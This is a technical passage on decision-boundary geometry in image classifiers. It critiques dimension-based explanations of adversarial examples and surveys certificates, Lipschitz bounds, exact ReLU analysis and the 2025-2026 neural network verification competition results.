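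Each search started from a training image outside the target class and used gradient steps within a random slice to raise the probability of the target class. The search was repeated ten times for each slice dimension, and an S-shaped curve was fitted to the probabilities reached. The effective dimension of the target was taken to be d − m\*, where m\* is the slice dimension at which the curve crossed 50%. For a ResNet with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000, so slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50%.

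The target region, like misclassified regions, has a literal dimension of the full 3,072. Its effective dimension summarises how easily random slices hit it, which depends on the region's size and the starting point.

For example, take a ball of radius R whose centre is L away from the start. A random m-dimensional slice typically passes the centre at a distance of L√(1 − m/d), so it hits the ball when m is at least about d(1 − R²/L²). The effective dimension is therefore about dR²/L². With d = 3,072, a ball of radius 10 has 3,072 dimensions wherever it is, but its effective dimension is 768 when its centre is 20 away and 2,539 when its centre is 11 away.

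Fort and colleagues based their method on a theorem by Gordon, which applies to targets of any shape. According to the theorem, small random slices almost always miss a target whose projection onto a sphere around the starting point is narrow. If such slices hit the target reliably, its projection must therefore be wide. The effective dimension is the square of the projection's width.

Linear classifiers can also have a high effective dimension. Confidence in one of ten classes depends on nine score gaps, one for each rival class. If the scores are linear functions of the input, a search in a random nine-dimensional slice has nine unknowns for nine linear equations, so it can normally set the gaps to any values and reach any confidence. A linear ten-class classifier therefore has an effective dimension of at least 3,063 for every class, however far its boundary is from the data. This assumes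 that the search can move any distance, and Fort and colleagues describe no limit on perturbation length or pixel values.

### What changes the effective dimension

The effective dimension was higher for networks trained on more images (from 250 up to the full 50,000) and for wider networks. It was lower for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which learn nothing that applies to new images.

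Averaging the probabilities of several networks was an exception, because it raised accuracy but lowered the effective dimension. The intersection rule may explain this. If the average is high only where the networks agree, an input has to satisfy every network's conditions at once, so the numbers of conditions add up. Two networks that each need slices of 30 dimensions would together need slices of about 60. Fort and colleagues found that this sum fitted small groups of networks surprisingly well.

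They also found that networks with higher effective dimension were more robust to Gaussian noise and to the 15 kinds of image corruption in a standard test. The networks had 11 different widths, with 15 random starts for each, so width may have increased both the dimension and the robustness without either affecting the other.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. Despite the name, it is a full-dimensional region, like the targets above. They sampled points from the region and estimated the dimension of the sample, rather than using random slices as before.

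Salvatore and colleagues started each sample from noise, drawing every pixel value at random between 0 and 1. They then followed the gradient to raise the probability of the chosen class, keeping the pixel values in range, and stopped once the probability passed a threshold. They generated up to a million samples per class and used two estimators.

The first is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, the ratio is

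(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals k if k variances are the same and the rest are zero. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because one axis has most of the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero singular values.

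The second, the two-nearest-neighbours estimator, compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In m dimensions, the second-closest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the closest with probability 2^(−m), which is 25% for m = 2 and 0.1% for m = 10. Like the LID estimate of Ma and colleagues, the estimator uses only ratios of distances. Its estimates for networks were still rising with sample size at a million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

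| Images | Participation ratio | Input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-robust network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | over 130,000 | 150,528 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |

The second estimator gave about 150 for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks and 24 for the photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, gave results similar to the ResNet-50's. Its samples for both "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters looked like noise.

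### The argument from dimension to adversarial examples

Salvatore and colleagues take the dimension of the photographs as the dimension of the human concept. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that a network confidently labels exponentially more images "cat" than a person would. They call this gap exponential misalignment. The network's "cat" region then fills so much of the input space that every image, including every photograph of a dog, must be close to it. They conclude that networks cannot become robust until their regions shrink to roughly the dimension of human concepts.

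The account predicts that more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension, and that regions of lower dimension should be farther from any given point. Both correlations were clear in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The average squared distance from a noise image to the region was about 600 for the networks whose regions had the lowest dimension, and it fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances and a similar ordering of the networks. Both trends also held for robust ImageNet models.

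### Whether high dimension makes a region close

Salvatore and colleagues support the step from dimension to closeness with a simple model, in which the region is a flat, filled ellipsoid with m dimensions, placed at random in the cube of valid images. A coordinate drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the difference between two such coordinates has variance 1/6. On average, the squared distance from a noise image to the ellipsoid is about

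(d − m)/6 + (max{0, √(m/6) − R})²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second from the distance to its edge in the others.

If m is 3,060 and R is at least 22.6, the second term vanishes and the squared distance is 2. If m is 250 and the ellipsoid is still wide enough to remove the second term, the squared distance is 470. Salvatore and colleagues predict this pattern. But an ellipsoid with 3,060 dimensions and a radius of 1 has a squared distance of 468, almost the same as the 250-dimensional one. A region has to be large as well as high-dimensional to be close to everything. Neither estimator measures size, since doubling every distance between samples changes neither result.

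The confident regions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes cannot all be large in volume. A network cannot assign a probability over 80% to two classes at once, so these regions do not overlap. On average, each occupies at most a thousandth of the cube of valid images, although each has a participation ratio close to the maximum.

A region can lie near most noise images without filling much of the space. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube guarantees that any region with 10% of the cube's volume is within 0.51 of at least half of all noise images. For a region with only 10⁻²⁰ of the volume, the guaranteed distance is 3.7, compared with a diagonal of 55 for the CIFAR-10 cube. Gilmer and colleagues likewise derived a relationship between the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error for a given number of input dimensions, without using the dimension of the error region.

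Photographs are not spread evenly through the cube, so this guarantee does not extend to them. The two circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, with radii 1 and 3, are a counterexample to the claim that robustness requires low-dimensional regions. In 501 dimensions, the ideal classifier assigns a point to the inner circle if x₁² + x₂² is below 4. Every point on either circle is 1 away from the boundary, the greatest distance possible. Within a cube of side 8 around the origin, the region for the inner class has a participation ratio of almost 500, compared with 2 for the circle. The classifier is as robust as possible on its data despite having the kind of dimension mismatch that Salvatore and colleagues describe.

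### The influence of the starting noise

The estimates also depend on where the search begins. If the network's region is close to every noise image, the search moves each image only slightly, and the million samples are still almost pure noise. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* warns that the usual estimators of the participation ratio are substantially biased when samples are limited. For N samples of pure noise, the expected value is about

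d / (1 + (d − 1)/N).

With d = 3,072 and a million samples, this is 3,063. The value reported for the non-robust network, 3,060, is therefore almost exactly what one would get without any network. The variances of that network's samples also cluster around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12.

An online critique of the paper repeated the sampling, starting from images of a single uniform colour. The participation ratio was about 3 and the two-nearest-neighbours estimate was about 13. Uniform images can vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so a ratio of 3 again matches the starting images. The test was informal, but the result is what one would expect if a short search preserves most of the starting variation.

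The link between dimension and distance is partly built into the method, because samples keep the high dimension of the starting noise when the region is near but can take on the patterns that the search adds when it is far away. In the most robust networks, the average squared change reached about 600, more than twice the total variance of the starting noise (3,072/12 = 256).

Those long distances are also poor estimates of the true ones. The simple model allows a squared distance of at most 3,072/6 = 512. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph has a squared distance of roughly 450 from a noise image, so any such photograph that passes the confidence threshold is closer than the points the search found. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that their distances are upper bounds and note that the search tends to push pixel values to their extremes.

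### How the human dimension was estimated

Salvatore and colleagues searched the whole cube for inputs that qualify when they measured networks, but used only photographs when they measured people. If they had measured the network using only the photographs it classifies correctly, its dimension would also have been about 10, because an accurate network recognises nearly the same photographs as people do.

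A person still sees a cat when faint noise covers the picture, whatever the noise pattern. The set of images that people call cats therefore also contains small balls with all 3,072 dimensions. Faint noise has little effect on the participation ratio because the main variations between photographs are much larger, but stronger changes do affect it. The online critic surrounded the object with strong noise, leaving the images recognisable to a person, and reported that both estimators then gave about 250. That matches the participation ratio of the most robust networks. Nobody has yet sampled the human region by showing people images from the whole cube, most of which would look like static.

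The participation ratio of 10 for photographs conflicts with the 260 ± 30 that Fort and colleagues reported for single CIFAR-10 classes in 2022. The older figure is probably wrong, because they also reported that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in a class, which would limit the participation ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121.

### Cause and correlation in 18 networks

The 18 networks differ in size, training data and training method, as well as in robustness. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody trained them to have low-dimensional regions, which makes the correlation between dimension and robustness more interesting. But adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. Researchers could test this by penalising the dimension directly during training and checking whether robustness improves, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues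 did for curvature.

Confidence is another possible cause. The confidence threshold on ImageNet was 80%, but robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60–70%. A robust network's "perceptual manifold" therefore leaves out many photographs that the network classifies correctly, and the search has to go well past the decision boundary to reach it. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant would change this distance without changing any prediction. For example, with two classes, a network reaches 80% confidence 0.14 past the boundary if F = 10x₁ and 1.39 past it if F = x₁, although the two classifiers are equally robust.

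The results for single networks also fit the account only loosely. One of the 18 had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. The participation ratios of its classes still ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, which is close to half of all possible dimensions or more. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy had much lower ratios, between 80 and 140 for horses, dogs and deer. Some of its samples for these classes were recognisable, while all the samples from the less robust network looked like noise. Low dimension may therefore be a better sign of recognisable samples than of robustness.

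### Comparison with measurements around single images

If the account is right, every photograph should have confidently misclassified inputs nearby, in many directions and for many classes. For naturally trained networks, this agrees with Paiton and colleagues' greedy search, which found many short perturbations towards several other classes. Small random subspaces should also contain adversarial inputs. They do, but the square-root law for a flat boundary already explains this and predicts how long the perturbations must be.

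Salvatore and colleagues searched for confident examples of one chosen class, whereas an attacker needs only to reach the nearest boundary with any class, so their distances don't show how far photographs are from the decision boundary. For robust networks, the two kinds of distance differ greatly. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy fails on about 29% of test images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, including the images that it misclassifies without any attack. A perturbation of that size has an l2 length of at most 1.74, or about 3 when squared, while the squared distances to the lowest-dimensional regions were about 600.

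Wrong classes are close to photographs but take up a small share of the directions around them, at least out to about 40 times the boundary distance. In noise experiments, random vectors of that length fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, which conflicts with the idea that wrong classes fill most of the space.

A region's dimension also does not indicate which directions are short. The frequency swap of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues changed the margins but preserved the distances between images, so neither estimator would detect it if the class regions simply moved with the data. A single number for each class also cannot represent a local change in the boundary, such as the one around their 100 adversarially perturbed training images.

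## What local measurements can prove about the whole boundary

Every measurement so far covers a limited set of inputs, directions or distances. Some support exact statements about the boundary near one image, but extending such a statement to the rest of the input space requires a further assumption or a proof that uses the network's weights.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose the network assigns x to class i and an adversarial input x + r to another class. Then the distance from x to the decision boundary is at most ‖r‖, however the attack found r. Along the straight line from x to x + r, the score of class i minus the highest other score starts out positive and ends at zero or below. The scores are continuous, so this difference is zero at some point on the line, and that point lies on the boundary.

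A failed attack does not prove any minimum distance to the decision boundary, because it evaluates the network at a finite number of points and each correct prediction applies only to that point. Running more steps or a second attack can make a nearby boundary less plausible, unless the gradients are masked, but cannot rule it out.

To rule out a boundary point near x, someone has to prove that every point in a ball around x gets the same label. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the ball's radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the boundary. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.31 and a certificate covers a radius of 0.12, the distance is between 0.12 and 0.31. The certificate also guarantees that a point 0.05 from x is at least 0.07 from the boundary, but it gives no information about points outside the ball.

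Certificates for many images still cover very little of the input space. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶, while the cube of valid CIFAR-10 images has a volume of 1. Certified balls of this size around all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would together cover less than 10⁻³⁴⁶⁰ of the cube.

### Why random directions miss narrow intrusions

Suppose another class comes close to an image only inside a cone with its tip at the image and its axis along the unit vector e. Let t be the angle between the axis and the side of the cone. A search along random directions can detect the nearby class only if at least one direction is within an angle t of e.

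The share of directions that do so equals the share of the unit ball that the cone fills. For t between 45 and 90 degrees, this part of the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius sin t, whose centre lies on the axis at distance cos t from the tip. To see why, write a point of the cone as su, where u is a unit vector and s is between 0 and 1. Since u·e is at least cos t, the squared distance from su to the new centre is at most

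s² − 2s cos² t + cos² t.

This expression is largest at one of the ends, where it equals cos² t (at s = 0) or sin² t (at s = 1), and neither exceeds sin² t for these angles. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so

share ≤ (sin t)ᵈ = (1 − cos² t)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−d cos²(t)/2).

The last step uses 1 − z ≤ e⁻ᶻ. A slightly different ball gives the same final bound for narrower cones.

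For d = 3,072 and t = 60 degrees, the bound is e⁻³⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. The cone is 120 degrees wide, yet a trillion random directions would have less than a 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ chance of hitting it. Only about one random direction in six is within 89 degrees of the direction e, and fewer than one in a million is within 85 degrees.

Choosing orthogonal directions hardly helps. The squared cosines between e and a full set of 3,072 orthogonal directions add up to 1, which guarantees only that at least one of them, followed forwards or backwards, lies within 89 degrees of e. The 1,000 directions that He and colleagues followed from each CIFAR-10 image therefore describe typical directions and could all miss a wide intrusion. A gradient search like that of Paiton and colleagues can find such an intrusion, but only if the slope of the scores leads to it.

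### A pocket that finite checks cannot exclude

Suppose researchers know every score and gradient of a ReLU network inside a finite number of closed balls. If the balls leave part of the space uncovered, there is another ReLU network with the same scores and gradients inside the balls but a different boundary elsewhere.

To build it, choose a point p outside the balls. Because the balls are closed and finite in number, some distance δ > 0 separates p from all of them. Define

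b(x) = ReLU(1 − (|x₁ − p₁| + … + |xₙ − pₙ|)/δ).

The piecewise-linear bump b equals 1 at p and falls to 0 where the absolute coordinate differences from p add up to δ. Their sum is never smaller than the l2 distance, so b is zero at every point at least δ from p, including all points in the checked balls. A ReLU network can compute b because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For CIFAR-10, this takes 6,145 extra units, plus a few to carry the result through any later layers.

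We now add M·b(x) to the score of a rival class, where M is larger than that class's deficit at p. The scores in the checked balls stay the same, but the rival class has the highest score at p and in a small region around it.

For example, let F = 1 everywhere on a line, and suppose the checks cover the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 4 to 6. With p = 3 and δ = 0.5, subtracting 2b(x) from F leaves F unchanged on both intervals and creates a pocket of the rival class between 2.75 and 3.25.

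Local data alone therefore cannot prove that a class region is in one piece, or that a rival class is absent from an unchecked part of the space. The construction doesn't show that trained networks contain such pockets of a rival class. A proof that uses the network's weights could rule them out, because those weights include the weights of the extra units.

### When one ball determines everything

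The bump depends on the corners of ReLU. Activations such as the sigmoid and tanh are real-analytic, meaning they equal their Taylor series near every point. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so a network with these activations has analytic scores over the whole input space.

If two such networks have identical scores in one open ball, they have identical scores everywhere. Let D be the difference between their scores for any one class, and consider a straight line from the ball's centre to any other point. D is zero along the first part of the line, which lies inside the ball. Suppose D stopped being zero after some point q. All derivatives of D along the line are zero just before q, so by continuity they are zero at q. The Taylor series of D at q is then zero, so D is also zero a little way past q, which contradicts the choice of q.

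If the score function F is analytic, its exact values in any ball, however small, determine the entire boundary. The labels in that ball are not enough. For example, F = x₁ and F = x₁(10 − x₂) give the same labels wherever x₂ is below 10, but the second function has an additional boundary at x₂ = 10.

Finite precision removes the guarantee in practice. For example, the function F = 1 has no boundary, while F = 1 − 2σ(10(x₁ − 5)), where σ is the sigmoid, has one at x₁ = 5. Yet wherever x₁ is at most 1, the two functions differ by less than 10⁻¹⁷, so ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1.

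A more useful assumption is that the score follows a known formula with a limited number of unknowns. For example, the score of Gilmer and colleagues' simpler network is a quadratic function of 500 variables, and 125,751 exact scores at suitable points determine any such function.

### Limits on how fast the scores change

A limit on how fast F, the predicted class's lead over a rival, can change rules out pockets of that rival close to a checked point. F has a Lipschitz constant L if |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. If F(x) = m > 0, F must fall by m to reach zero, which takes a step of length at least m/L, so no boundary with that rival lies closer to x than m/L. With several rivals, the smallest of these radii applies.

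Multiplying the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices gives a valid L for the whole network, because each matrix stretches distances by at most its largest singular value and ReLU never increases them. This product is often far too large, because different layers may stretch different directions. If one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and leaves x₂ alone, and the next multiplies x₂ by 10 and leaves x₁ alone, the product is 100, although together they stretch distances only tenfold. The certified radius is then a tenth of what L = 10 would give.

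In two dimensions, a Lipschitz constant and a few measurements can prove that a whole region contains no decision boundary. Suppose the unit square is divided into 100 equal cells, L = 10, and F is at least 1 at the centre of every cell. Then F is positive at every point less than 0.1 from a centre. Every point of a cell is within 0.071 of its centre, so F is positive on the whole square. But covering the CIFAR-10 cube with balls of radius 0.1 would take more than 10⁶⁵³⁷ test points.

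### Random samples and known data

Random sampling supports claims about most images without covering the cube. If L = 20 for every pair of classes, an image needs a lead of at least 2 over every rival to exclude a boundary within 0.1. Suppose the network correctly classifies 870 of 1,000 images, drawn at random from a large collection, with such a lead. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p in a sample of N is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N), so an estimated 85% to 89% of the collection meets the same condition.

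The other 130 images may not be near the boundary, since L may be an overestimate. If an attack reaches the boundary within 0.1 for 40 of them, then between 40 and 130 images in the sample are within 0.1 of the boundary.

When a check succeeds in all N random trials, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a failure rate of 3/N would produce N straight successes with probability (1 − 3/N)ᴺ, which is about e⁻³, or 0.05. If Fawzi and colleagues' 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs were a random sample, then with 95% confidence their path search fails for less than about 0.3% of such pairs. This bound stays above zero however many trials succeed, and it doesn't apply to inputs from another source.

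Treating a failed search for counterexamples as a proof can produce many false results, even in 30 dimensions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,080 properties of small text classifiers with 30 inputs. SobolBox, a tool that samples a network's outputs and refines the most extreme ones, reported that at least 795 held. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 433 and found counterexamples to the other 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's results were wrong.

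If we know where the data lie, we have a much smaller set to cover. Suppose all inputs of a class lie on a circle of radius 1, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's example. With sixteen evenly spaced points on the circle, every input is within 0.2 of the nearest point. If each point has a correct certificate of radius 0.3, the classifier is right on the entire circle with a margin of at least 0.1, regardless of the input space's dimension.

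The same argument fails on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres because a new point there is typically much farther from the nearest training point than from the other class. For photographs, nobody knows exactly which set of images to cover.

### Exact pieces of a ReLU network

Exact methods compute the boundary from the network's weights. At a given input, each hidden ReLU unit is either active or inactive. All inputs with the same pattern of active units form a convex piece with flat sides, on which the network computes a single linear function. For a two-class network, *SplineCam* gives the whole boundary by solving the linear equation F = 0 for each piece, keeping the solutions that lie inside that piece, and taking their union over all pieces.

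For F = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, the pieces are the four quadrants of the plane. Where both coordinates are positive, the boundary is the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1. It continues as the ray x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative and the ray x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative. Where both are negative, F is −1, so there is no boundary.

A network with N hidden units can have up to 2ᴺ patterns, so listing every piece quickly becomes impossible. SplineCam therefore works on a polygon in a plane. The first layer's units cut the polygon along straight lines, and a thousand lines make at most 500,501 pieces. Inside each piece, the inputs to the second layer are linear, so its units also make straight cuts, and the process repeats up to the output.

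SplineCam took 134 seconds to find about 132,000 pieces for a network with 8,002 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The VGG experiments used average pooling instead of max-pooling, so those slices are exact for slightly modified networks.

A boundary point found in a slice gives an upper bound on any image's distance to the boundary, but a slice with no boundary points gives no lower bound. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

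### Why verification is hard

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. It must either find an allowed input that violates the condition or prove that none exists. For local robustness, the allowed inputs are usually all images within a fixed l-infinity distance of one photograph.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but no known method can always decide in polynomial time whether one exists. Such a method would also make it possible to solve, in polynomial time, every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

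One of these problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". In the network version, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable, ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. One output sums the clause units, and another sums the variable terms. Some input in the cube makes both outputs zero if and only if the clauses have a solution.

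NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many others are manageable. The 2025 competition included 100 problems translated from 3-SAT, with known answers and up to 100 variables each. Three tools solved all of them.

Most leading verifiers combine guaranteed bounds with case splitting. For example, let F(x) = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. Bounding the terms separately gives ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and −x ≥ −1, so F ≥ −0.5, which is too loose to show whether F is always positive. Splitting at zero gives two easier cases. When x ≥ 0, the first two terms cancel and F is exactly 0.5. When x < 0, ReLU(x) is zero and F is greater than 0.5. F is therefore always positive. This proof needs only two cases because there is one ReLU, but N units that may each be active or inactive can require up to 2ᴺ cases.

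### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the 2025 results of α,β-CROWN on six of the competition's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
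| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve, safety of control systems | 2 to 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The first three benchmarks had a limit of 100 seconds per property. The α,β-CROWN team designed them and removed the properties that a simpler method could prove, so α,β-CROWN would probably decide a larger share of unselected images. The transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy, and the perturbations could change each pixel value by only one brightness level out of 255. Some of the properties behind the VGG-16 result, which looks best, allowed changes to only a single pixel.

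The 2026 main track had 3,373 properties and included all six of these benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). VGG-16 was still the largest network, and α,β-CROWN won again.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. In 2025, a tool called NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's reports were wrong. One of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees. SoundnessBench, another benchmark, contains only properties with counterexamples, some deliberately hidden from standard attacks. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of these properties as proved, and CORA, which came fourth, wrongly reported 18.

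Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so even a correct proof may not hold for the network as a computer runs it. In 2025, some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore fixed one reference version of the software. A counterexample that missed the output condition by at most 10⁻⁴ still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Where F has a slope of 1, an uncertainty of 10⁻⁴ in F makes the boundary's position uncertain by the same amount.

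Certified regions can have shapes other than balls and boxes. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) start from a single input and use a solver to prove that its exact values rule out every other class. They then extract from the proof a weaker condition that still rules out those classes. The inputs that meet this condition form a region that can follow a slanted boundary. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 200 units, this took about ten seconds per digit, and most versions described the region with 209 inequalities. Points outside the region may still belong to the same class, so its edge is not necessarily the decision boundary.

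### Properties of the whole input space

A classifier that uses at least two classes always has inputs arbitrarily close to its decision boundary, so global robustness cannot require every input to be at least ε away. A workable definition requires that distance only for inputs where the leading class is ahead by at least m. A Lipschitz constant of at most m/ε for this lead guarantees that the definition is met, but a less conservative check has to compare the network's scores at two inputs at once.

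The competition's original specification language could not express such comparisons directly. Ladner and colleagues describe the version released in 2026, which can refer to several applications of the same network. One benchmark that requires the new version tests the five-input ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, which also involves comparing pairs of inputs.

Verifiers have proved some properties over an entire input space, but only for small problems. In the cersyve benchmark, a verifier must determine whether a safety condition holds for every state of a control system within fixed limits. In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided all 12 cases. The networks had two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

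For image classifiers and language models, Lee and colleagues searched for violations of a claim about the whole boundary instead of checking all of it. They concentrated on inputs where the leading classes nearly tie, but also sampled the rest of the space so that the search would not stay in one small region. A single violation refutes the claim, but finding none does not prove it.
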